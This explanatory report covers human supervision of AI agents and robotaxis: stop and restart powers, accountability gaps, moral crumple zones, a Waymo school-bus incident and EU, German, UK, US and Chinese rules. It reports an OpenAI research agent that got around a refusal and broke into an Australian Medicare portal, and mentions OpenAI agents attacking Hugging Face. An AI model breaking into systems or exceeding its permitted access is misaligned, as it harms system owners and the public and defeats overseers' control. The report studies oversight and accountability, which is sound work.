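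The third design is usually the best of these because the most important power, stopping the agent, does not depend on the agent's judgement. A supervisor who can stop a faulty agent has time to repair or replace it.

An order to stop can do harm too. The Texas system could do little except keep parked cars from starting and sound their horns, and people still lost wages. A hijacker who stopped a thousand moving robotaxis would do far more damage. An order to stop should therefore send an agent into its safe fallback state, which for a car usually means leaving the lane first. This gives the agent some discretion again, because it decides when stopping is safe, and a faulty agent might never decide that it is. With software, a deadline can prevent that. A billing agent could have 60 seconds to finish its current account before the billing system cuts off its access. But a short deadline could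 force a car on an expressway to stop in its lane, which the fallback state is meant to prevent.

Restarting a robot deserves more protection than stopping it. If one person can stop a robot but two must agree to restart it, a single stolen login can cause a delay but can't restart a faulty robot. The company also needs a separate way to restart its fleet, or a hijacker who controls the main channel can keep the fleet stopped.

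Some refusals do not depend on the agent's judgment. The daily limit in the invoice design would stop both a hijacker and a faulty agent from sending a flood of small payments. But somebody must be able to raise the limit in an emergency, and that person's login would be the most valuable one for an attacker to steal.

### A few people commanding many agents

A president, a general or a company's chief executive may have every right to command a fleet of agents and still use it for something illegal. Leaders of large organisations have always needed other people to carry out their orders, which limits what they can do. The worry is that obedient agents would remove this check.

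Suppose an official wants to have political opponents arrested unlawfully. If the plan needs 1,000 police officers and clerks, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or alerting a judge, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If agents do most of the work and only ten people need to know, that chance rises to about 90%. The agents would also work at night and would not talk to journalists or hesitate to act against someone they knew.

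One objection is that this calculation overstates how likely people are to refuse. They don't decide independently, and someone who has watched 50 colleagues obey is more likely to obey too, especially if they could lose their job by refusing. Large numbers of people have carried out terrible orders throughout history. This weakens the case but doesn't remove it, because a few people in the right places can be enough to expose or delay a plan, and agents could replace those people.

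Agents also depend on technicians and the staff of power stations and data centres, who could refuse to keep them running. Today that is a strong safeguard against anything that lasts more than a few days. It becomes weaker as agents take over the maintenance, and it may be too slow if the damage is done in an afternoon. Others expect a balance of power because opponents, courts and rival companies will have their own agents, but that depends on how evenly agents are distributed. Moltbook's 17,000 owners had an average of 88 registered agents each, but that average is possible even if one person had a hundred thousand.

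Agents that refused illegal orders from anyone would restore part of the lost check. But their developer would decide what they treated as illegal, so some of the commander's power would pass to a company that nobody elected. An elected government also relies on its forces to obey, and if the army's machines refused a lawful order from a newly elected leader, they would be obstructing democracy.

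Dividing the authority to give large commands is safer than relying on the commander's restraint or the agents' judgement. Two-person approval and limits on reach can do this, but an approver who reports to the commander offers little protection, since the commander can replace anyone who refuses. For orders that could be used against citizens, the second approval should come from an institution whose members the commander can't dismiss, such as a court.

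## Who answers when a supervised agent causes harm?

Dividing authority among several people makes a fleet of agents harder to misuse, but it can also leave nobody clearly answerable when something goes wrong. Asking "Who is responsible?" mixes up four questions that can have different answers. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot runs over a visitor's foot:

| Question | What settles it | In the hospital |
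|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | What would have happened otherwise | The robot, and the porter whose trolley blocked its camera |
| Who is to blame? | Who did wrong without a good excuse | Perhaps a mechanic who skipped an inspection, perhaps nobody |
| Who must explain? | Who owes the injured person an account | The hospital |
| Who must pay? | Law, contracts and insurance | The hospital or its insurer |

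The porter helped cause the injury, but he is not to blame if he had no reason to expect a robot there. The hospital may have to pay even if all its staff were careful.

### Control and knowledge

A person usually deserves blame for harm only if she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Ignorance excuses a nurse who gives the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, but not a lorry driver who never checks his brakes and so doesn't know they have failed, since he could easily have found out.

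With ordinary machines, these conditions make it fairly clear who is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes an operating manual as a handover of control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

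Matthias argues that machines that learn break this division. His argument has four premises:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if she could foresee it and had enough control over it.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee or control what they do in a particular case.
3. If neither of them meets the conditions for blame, nobody else does.
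4. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It follows that some harm will be nobody's fault, and that such harm will increase as automated systems spread. This is the responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

Matthias describes a vehicle on Mars that a technician on Earth steers through a sandstorm. The technician's signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns which terrain is easy to cross and chooses its own route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no such command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

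Matthias argues that adding a supervisor does not solve the problem. He considers supervision impossible when a machine knows more than its operator or acts too fast for her. A program that diagnoses cancer in places without a specialist would be pointless if a specialist had to check every result. He adds that an agent may act out of its creator's sight, so the creator learns of a fault only much later.

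The weakest step in Matthias's argument is the inference that people are not to blame for an action they could not predict. A lift manufacturer may not know which passenger its software will strand, but may know that this happens once in 10,000 trips. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they don't guarantee that a machine will work. But people can deserve blame for running a known risk. A man who throws bricks off a roof is to blame if he hits someone, even though he could not predict whom. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point, although it is the main one for a company that chooses how to supervise its agents.

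### More than one gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame. A crash may involve a driver, a car manufacturer, two software suppliers and a regulator, each with a reasonable excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their decisions to each other. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why a program reached its diagnosis.
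- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain decisions to citizens. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not say why it had made mistakes.
- **Active responsibility:** people don't see preventing harm as their job, or can't do it. A soldier may know the laws of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

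All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long caused harm through small contributions from dozens of people, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The idea of a gap is more useful today because it also covers the many agents that do not change their rules after release but are still hard to predict or explain.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for meaningful human control, which means fitting the whole system of people and machines to the relevant human reasons and abilities. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had set out two conditions for such control in 2018. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter morally, such as a pedestrian's safety. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise their responsibility for it.

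Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly. Automatic brakes can meet both if they reliably stop for pedestrians and an engineer who knows their limits answers for them. A clerk who approves 400 requests a day without understanding them is directly involved in every decision but does not meet the tracing condition. It is hard to decide how much understanding is enough, since an engineer may know how often an agent fails without knowing why it sent one particular contract to a stranger.

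### Is there really a gap?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the first premise, at least as a complete account of responsibility. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can extend to new technology. People can still object to what a machine did and correct it. Correcting the machine helps to prevent the next accident, but an injured person may want an apology from someone who could have acted differently, which retraining a car does not provide.

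In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs questions whether a machine's unpredictability makes people blameless for the harm it causes. He asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to say exactly when it arises and why it would be bad. It is easier to explain why the gap would be bad when companies could save money by using it to avoid responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to be careful.

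Others object that the second premise considers only control over individual actions. Designers and deployers choose which agent to use, what it may do and who watches it, and they can answer for those choices. Deborah Johnson argues similarly in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap arises depends on human decisions about responsibility rather than on the technology alone.

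Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who accept that some harm will be nobody's fault but deny that this is a new problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller argue that society can accept the remaining accidents if engineers make failures as rare as technically feasible and the technology reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming its conclusion, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge but are still working it out for AI.

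The argument about designers' and deployers' choices is the strongest reply for supervised agents, because companies can usually measure how often their arrangements fail. But it doesn't remove every gap, since a company may test an agent thoroughly, supervise it well and still cause harm that nobody could have expected. In that case there may be no one to blame, but the company can still explain what happened and pay for the damage.

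### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can be blamed for harm even if they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and this person similarly protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame.

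The best-known case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An automated Uber test car, a Volvo, hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, with safety operator Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's 2019 investigation, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two operators to one.

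Vasquez does not fit Elish's description perfectly, because she could have braked at any time. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that rarely required intervention, and people's attention tends to lapse during such work.

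Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, which supports Elish's warning about how blame is distributed, though it does not make Vasquez blameless.

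Experiments suggest that many people would divide blame in a similar way. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about imagined crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Both made mistakes in the Tempe crash, where the car failed to brake and Vasquez failed to watch the road.

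People do not always blame the machine less than the human. *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,045 participants in total. The participants judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human caused an equivalent one, and they blamed the automation and its creators more. The two studies' results are easier to reconcile if a human mistake gives people someone else to blame. Both used hypothetical crashes and measured how people assign blame, not who deserves it.

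### Who answers for the school bus error?

In Austin, the Waymo car had stopped correctly for a school bus before an assistant's wrong answer sent it past. Nobody was hurt, so the question is who answers for an illegal manoeuvre and the danger to children:

| Question | The assistant | Waymo | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused it? | Yes, by answering "No" | Yes, by designing the prompt and letting one answer release the car | Yes, by driving past the bus |
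| To blame? | Only if a careful person with the same view and time would have answered correctly | Yes, if it could have expected such errors and prevented them at a reasonable cost | No |
| Must explain? | To Waymo and investigators | To the school district, investigators and the public | No, but its recordings are evidence |
| Should pay for any harm? | Normally not | Yes, as the company that runs the service | No |

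The assistant controlled the answer but not the wording of the question, the number of colleagues on duty or what the car did next. If the screen clearly showed a bus with its stop arms out, neither the ambiguous wording nor Waymo's measurement of handling time excuses the answer. If the view was poor or the prompt rushed the assistant, more of the blame belongs to Waymo.

Waymo's responsibility is easier to see across many requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that its assistants answer 20,000 questions about school buses a year and get one in 1,000 wrong. Waymo can then expect about 20 illegal passes a year, though it cannot predict which buses they will involve. It could require a second assistant to confirm every "No" before a car moves. If the two made mistakes independently, the expected number would fall to 0.02 a year, but in practice it would fall less because the same question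 could confuse both.

The school district had also given Waymo specific warnings, and federal regulators had opened an inquiry in October. The NTSB says another Waymo car passed a stopped bus on a special-needs route two days after the assistant's error. The incidents may not all share a cause, but they gave Waymo good reason to check every part of how its cars handle school buses, including the role of human assistants.

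The law scholar Matthew Wansley also focuses on companies. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), he calls remote helpers' work safety-critical, whether they advise or steer, and warns that they can misread a situation or become fatigued. He proposes adversarial audits and emergency simulations to find these risks before an accident. An auditor could ask 500 assistants the school bus question to find out whether one person was careless or the question was bad.

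Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning. If people were driving them, each driver could answer for the decision to pass. The Waymo car was empty, and the decision was divided among an assistant, a program and the managers who had set the rules. If Waymo dismissed the assistant but kept asking assistants the same question, it would be using the assistant as a moral crumple zone.

### The Medicare portal

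A case in Australia involved a different failure. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, knew what its agent had done but took weeks to tell the people affected. The company had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved non-public statistics and internal files, but the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

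Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
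| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as dating the break-in to July 18. That may be a mistake for June 18, which was still the date in California when the agent entered the portal.

The break-in is a plausible example of Matthias's gap. Nobody told the agent to get around a refusal, and it acted where its creator could not see it. But people at OpenAI had chosen to run it without the usual safeguards of a public model and to let it reach live websites. It is debatable whether they should have foreseen this behaviour in June, since they could not yet have learned from the attack OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July.

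People at OpenAI knew about the break-in during the 29 days between documenting it and giving notice, and could have reported it then, so the gap does not explain the delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because OpenAI had found the incident while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but it could have sent a short warning before completing its investigation. Services Australia left the portal online until September 15, so anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it for 34 days after OpenAI documented the incident.

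The government also lost time because OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on September 15 but rated the incident "low" in impact. KBIA reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22. Before that briefing, Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Such an agreement could have protected a system that had not yet been repaired, but it could also have delayed a public explanation.

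Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, eventually answered questions before a parliamentary committee in Sydney in October. He said that the break-in should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. If so, the delay over Medicare was technically avoidable.

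Shi and DiFranzo draw on a definition of accountability in which somebody must answer to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and require a correction. The hearing was such a forum, whereas logs can only serve as evidence for one. Of the 63 public documents they examined, only two clearly described how to recover from a mistake, and only one clearly described how to challenge an action. The Australian government could summon a company to a hearing, but a person whose hotel booking an agent wrongly cancelled may have only a support address.

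In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. One was to consider mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Albanese also promised laws requiring rapid notice. According to Information Age, the government published the recommendations but not the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

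### What to settle before an agent starts work

Many of these problems arose because nobody had decided who would do what after a failure. A company needs to name a person who answers for each agent, and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. For the agent that pays invoices, this could be the finance director. Suppliers should be able to reach her without relying on someone to check a general inbox once a day. Organisations that an agent might affect also need to name someone to receive warnings, or a prompt warning may sit unread.

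Naming a person as accountable can create a moral crumple zone unless she has authority to match her duty. If the finance director answers for wrong payments, she must be able to pause the queue, lower the payment limits and refuse to add more agents than her staff can supervise. If the chief executive can overrule her on any of these, he should answer for the result. A remote assistant who can only reply "Yes" or "No" should be accountable for taking reasonable care, while the managers should be accountable for the question the assistant is asked and the assistant's workload.

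Records should cover these managers' decisions as well as the agent's actions. In the Austin case, an investigator would need a record of the assistant's screen and response time, the earlier error rates, and the reasons for the prompt's wording. Without the error rates and those reasons, the records would clearly document only the assistant's mistake. The company also needs to keep the records long enough. In August, OpenAI could find the June break-in only because it still had data from the run.

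Deciding in advance who will pay for harm is easier than deciding who will be to blame. The company could promise to refund any customer its agent overcharges, regardless of fault. The customer would get her money quickly, and the company could take longer to find out whether a clerk, a supplier or nobody was at fault. It should still look for the cause after paying, because otherwise it may overcharge customers again.

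A deadline for notice should begin when the company has good reason to suspect harm, not when it has finished investigating. The company can first send a short message stating which system the agent reached, when, and whether the weakness is still open, then follow with a fuller account. It should tell the system's owner before the public, so that the owner can fix the weakness before attackers learn of it. A 48-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia by August 14 at the latest, 27 days earlier than it did.

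Such a deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the break-in, and a company could delay its duty to report by not checking its agents' records. Companies therefore also need a schedule for these checks. If OpenAI had checked every week, recognised the break-in at the next check and reported it within 48 hours, Services Australia would have known by June 28.

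## What do laws require of supervisors and operators?

Companies that use agents can decide many of these matters themselves, but laws determine some of them. Laws can regulate who may supervise an agent, what the agent must let the supervisor see and do, how many staff the company needs, how fast they must respond, what the company must report, and who pays for harm. The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of software and mostly regulates the supervisor's abilities. Rules for driverless vehicles are more specific about emergencies and liability.

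### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is addressed to the provider. Its current text has five paragraphs, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. An example of such misuse is a recruiter letting a hiring agent reject people without ever looking at its decisions.

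Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, for example by making it hold every rejection until a person releases it. The provider can also specify measures for the employer to carry out, such as a weekly review of 50 rejected applications.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do:

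| Clause | What the supervisor must be able to do | With a hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows it misreads career breaks and sees when its rejection rate jumps |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she tends to accept its ranking |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank |
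| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt it without losing applications it has half processed |

The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much to its judgement. Clause (b) looks like the weakest protection, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most silent errors despite a warning.

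Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, even though a wrong match there can lead to someone being detained.

### What deployers must do, and from when

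According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer that uses the hiring agent must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The employer must also monitor the agent. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. It must also tell its workers before it uses such a system at work, and tell applicants that the system is involved in decisions about them.

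Deployers must keep the agent's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be long enough to investigate most sudden failures, but perhaps not a hiring bias that emerges slowly.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. Hiring software is in the first group, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market when their date arrives generally stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

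Many agents will remain outside these rules. An agent that pays invoices or writes code would not normally count as high-risk, even if it could do a lot of damage. General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their use is open-ended. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the provider's material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

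Robotaxis are outside Article 14 for a different reason. The Act lists vehicles among the products that have their own safety legislation, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to those products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). EU lawmakers must take the Act's oversight requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules.

### Do these duties fit fast, numerous agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a person can follow what an agent is doing in real time and then stop it or reverse its actions, and that this kind of control is difficult to establish. If a hiring agent and its helpers processed 2,000 applications an hour, one recruiter would have 1.8 seconds for each. Article 14 sets no limit on how many agents or decisions one person may oversee.

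Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that emergency switches will work, because someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger them. That is a good objection to automatic switches, but clause (e) is about a stop that a person can use. A person can react to an event nobody had listed, though she may struggle to notice it in time. Their doubt about reversing an agent's actions is harder to answer, since there is no earlier state to return to once 500 applicants have read their rejections.

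Providers of hiring agents often build them on another company's model. These providers must explain the agents' limits to employers, but Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough for them to do so.

They also read the Act as requiring providers to specify oversight measures but not requiring deployers to carry them out, which is more debatable. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and its third paragraph mentions "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". An employer that skipped the weekly review specified in the provider's instructions could have trouble persuading a court that the review was optional.

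Article 14 is worded vaguely enough to accommodate agents. Paragraph 3 ties oversight to autonomy, so a regulator could decide that an agent able to reject 2,000 people an hour needs a 24-hour delay before any rejection goes out. But providers usually assess their own compliance, and the technical standards that should clarify their duties were unfinished when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote. They expected the standards in the last quarter of 2026.

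Somebody will also have to decide how to measure "effective" oversight, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as an unsolved problem. Planting errors could partly solve it. A provider that claims recruiters can spot anomalies could plant 100 errors and report how many the recruiters found and how long they took.

### Who may supervise a vehicle?

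Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren* explains that the vehicle needs no driver, but a natural person must act as its "technical supervisor" and be able to intervene in an emergency. A regulation reproduced by Verkehrslexikon sets duties for the supervisor, the manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it. As issued in 2022, the regulation required the supervisor to have a driving licence and an engineering or similar technical qualification.

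California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a remote operator with a driving licence. The United States has no federal standard for remote staff. Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local licence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey does not consider this a substitute for passing a US test. At Motional, everyone has a US licence except a few assistants who could not get one because of a physical disability.

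Motional's exception shows a weakness in using licences as the standard. A licence covers knowledge of traffic law and the physical ability to drive, but someone who only advises a car needs just the knowledge. An engineering degree is even less relevant to deciding what a car should do at a school bus. A test in which assistants judge recorded scenes under local traffic law would be more relevant than a licence or a degree.

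Remote drivers need to be able to drive, but an ordinary licence may not be enough. BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, points out that remote drivers see the road through video and other channels, so they need different abilities than a driver in the vehicle does.

### What must the vehicle let its supervisor do?

German law sets out in unusual detail how a driverless vehicle and its supervisor must interact. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the information she needs to judge it. She can approve the proposal or give the vehicle another manoeuvre, which it must not carry out if it would endanger people. She must also be able to deactivate the automated driving at any time.

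In Austin, by contrast, the Waymo car sent its assistant a question about the bus. An assistant who has to approve "pass the bus" can see what will follow from her answer. Requiring her approval might have prevented the mistake, but only if the software had detected that passing could be illegal.

Under the German Act, a vehicle that has to wait must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights, with due regard to the traffic (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren*, 2021). A car that stopped in the fast lane, as some did in Wuhan, would break this rule if it could still have reached the shoulder. China's new standard will similarly require cars that lose their link to stop safely on their own.

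Germany has a separate regulation for direct control. It has been in force since December 1, 2025 and allows companies to test remote driving on public roads for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The driver steers from a control room and follows the traffic through cameras and sensors. The regulation covers approvals, technical requirements and responsibilities.

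When there are two sets of rules, somebody must decide which one applies. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of an assistant who decides when a car should take its turn at a one-lane bridge. Rules that apply only to people who steer would not cover that decision.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies more on the licensing of companies. For journeys without a responsible person in the vehicle, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. A separate authorised company, such as the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act leaves many practical requirements to later regulations. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with smaller pilots before then.

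### Staffing and response times

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines that call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty for 3,000 cars instead of about 70. Apollo Go would have needed over 330 safety officers for its cars in Wuhan, but having more staff per car is of limited use when they cannot move the cars.

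German law sets inspection intervals but no ratio. The keeper must have the whole vehicle checked every 90 days and include a test drive in the regular pre-departure checks. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the industry association Bitkom, calls the 90-day interval disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. But self-diagnosis can't find a fault in the diagnostic system, so this is a better argument for longer intervals than for no inspections.

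California regulates emergency response more than staffing. A law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and to fit driverless cars with a device that lets officials talk to remote staff. Companies have two minutes after an official's message to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. The law addresses the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but an order to leave does little to help a car that is already stuck behind others.

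### What companies have to disclose

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to tell him how often their remote staff intervene. His report does not give their reasons. Tesla considers the number a trade secret. Competitors could probably learn something about how mature a company's software is from its intervention rate, which may be a fair reason not to publish it. It is a weaker reason to withhold the rate from a safety regulator, which could keep it confidential.

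Details of individual crashes have been easier to obtain. Tesla initially withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes from NHTSA's public data as confidential, but later released them. The public learned only from those descriptions that remote operators were driving in the fence and barricade crashes.

In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and would soon introduce a bill. The bill would set standards for network delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require more reporting. The announcement imposed no legal duties, and Markey's report found that companies were setting their own thresholds without federal rules.

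Under Britain's 2024 Act, a company commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they need. California's 2026 law lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, such as by illegally passing a school bus. The notice leaves a record even when nobody crashes.

Regulators who issue permits have more leverage over companies than a senator who sends them questions. After the Wuhan stoppage, China halted new permits nationwide, which prompted companies to review their own operations, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The halt also affected Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not failed.

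### Who pays?

German law makes the keeper liable for harm regardless of fault, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A Bundestag research paper (2026) identifies the technical supervisor as a new party who can also be liable. The keeper must buy insurance that covers the supervisor, so a single mistake need not ruin her financially. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, note that the Act assigns duties mainly to keepers and that a private owner could hardly fulfil them. This matters more for someone who buys a driverless car for personal use than for a robotaxi company.

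In the UK, if an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to wait for an operator, a manufacturer and a software supplier to settle who was at fault.

US law is less settled. Some state laws define the automated driving system as the "driver", which leaves the legal status of remote assistance unclear, according to Yoshida in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*. If a remote assistant's wrong answer causes a crash, the legal driver is a computer, which has no money to pay damages. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, accuses the industry of campaigning for state laws that make owners, fleet operators or the computer responsible instead of the manufacturer. Shifting responsibility from the manufacturer to the fleet operator has little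 effect when one company makes the driving system and runs the fleet, as Waymo does, but it matters much more when a small taxi firm buys cars whose software it can't inspect or change.

### Fixed limits or evidence of safety?

Wansley proposes a more flexible approach in *Backroom Drivers* (2026), whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog. Regulators would uncover unreasonable risks in "remote facilitation", his term for both advice and direct control, and companies would choose how to manage those risks.

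Wansley suggests three tools. In an adversarial audit, someone looks for weaknesses, for example by showing assistants misleading scenes. An emergency simulation could send a company's staff as many requests as they would get in a blackout and measure how long each car waits. Emergency geofencing keeps cars out of a dangerous area, and California now requires companies to do this when an official requests it.

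A fixed ratio is easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to count people and cars, but it doesn't limit each assistant's workload. Suppose a law allowed 40 cars per assistant, two companies both assigned that many, and each request took a minute. If each of the first company's cars asked for help once every four hours, each assistant would have ten minutes of work an hour. If each of the second company's cars asked twice an hour, each assistant would have 80 minutes of work an hour and could never catch up.

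A limit on network delay makes more sense for direct control than for remote assistance, because the delay's effect on a moving car is easy to calculate. A regulator could require that a car travel no more than one metre while the picture reaches the remote driver and the command comes back. This would allow a round trip of 0.22 seconds at 10 mph and 1.1 seconds at 2 mph. No comparable figure exists for remote assistance, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for it.

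The main alternative to fixed limits is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can cover things a ratio can't, such as what happens if every car needs help at once. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, lists monitoring, training, robust communications, collaboration between teams and incident management as key to a good operations centre. A safety case could explain how a company handles each of them. But the company writes the argument itself, and a regulator without enough engineers may be unable to judge how strong it is.

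Audits can test some of these claims, but they can't rule out rare errors. If an auditor shows a school bus to 500 assistants and all of them answer correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. With 20,000 such questions a year, that would mean 120 wrong answers. Only the company's own records are large enough to reveal errors that rare, so audits need mandatory reporting alongside them.

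Reporting rules can also create bad incentives. If companies had to publish only the number of requests for help per mile, a car that guessed what to do at a dark traffic light would look better than one that requested help. Regulators should therefore also collect waiting times, wrong answers and traffic violations.

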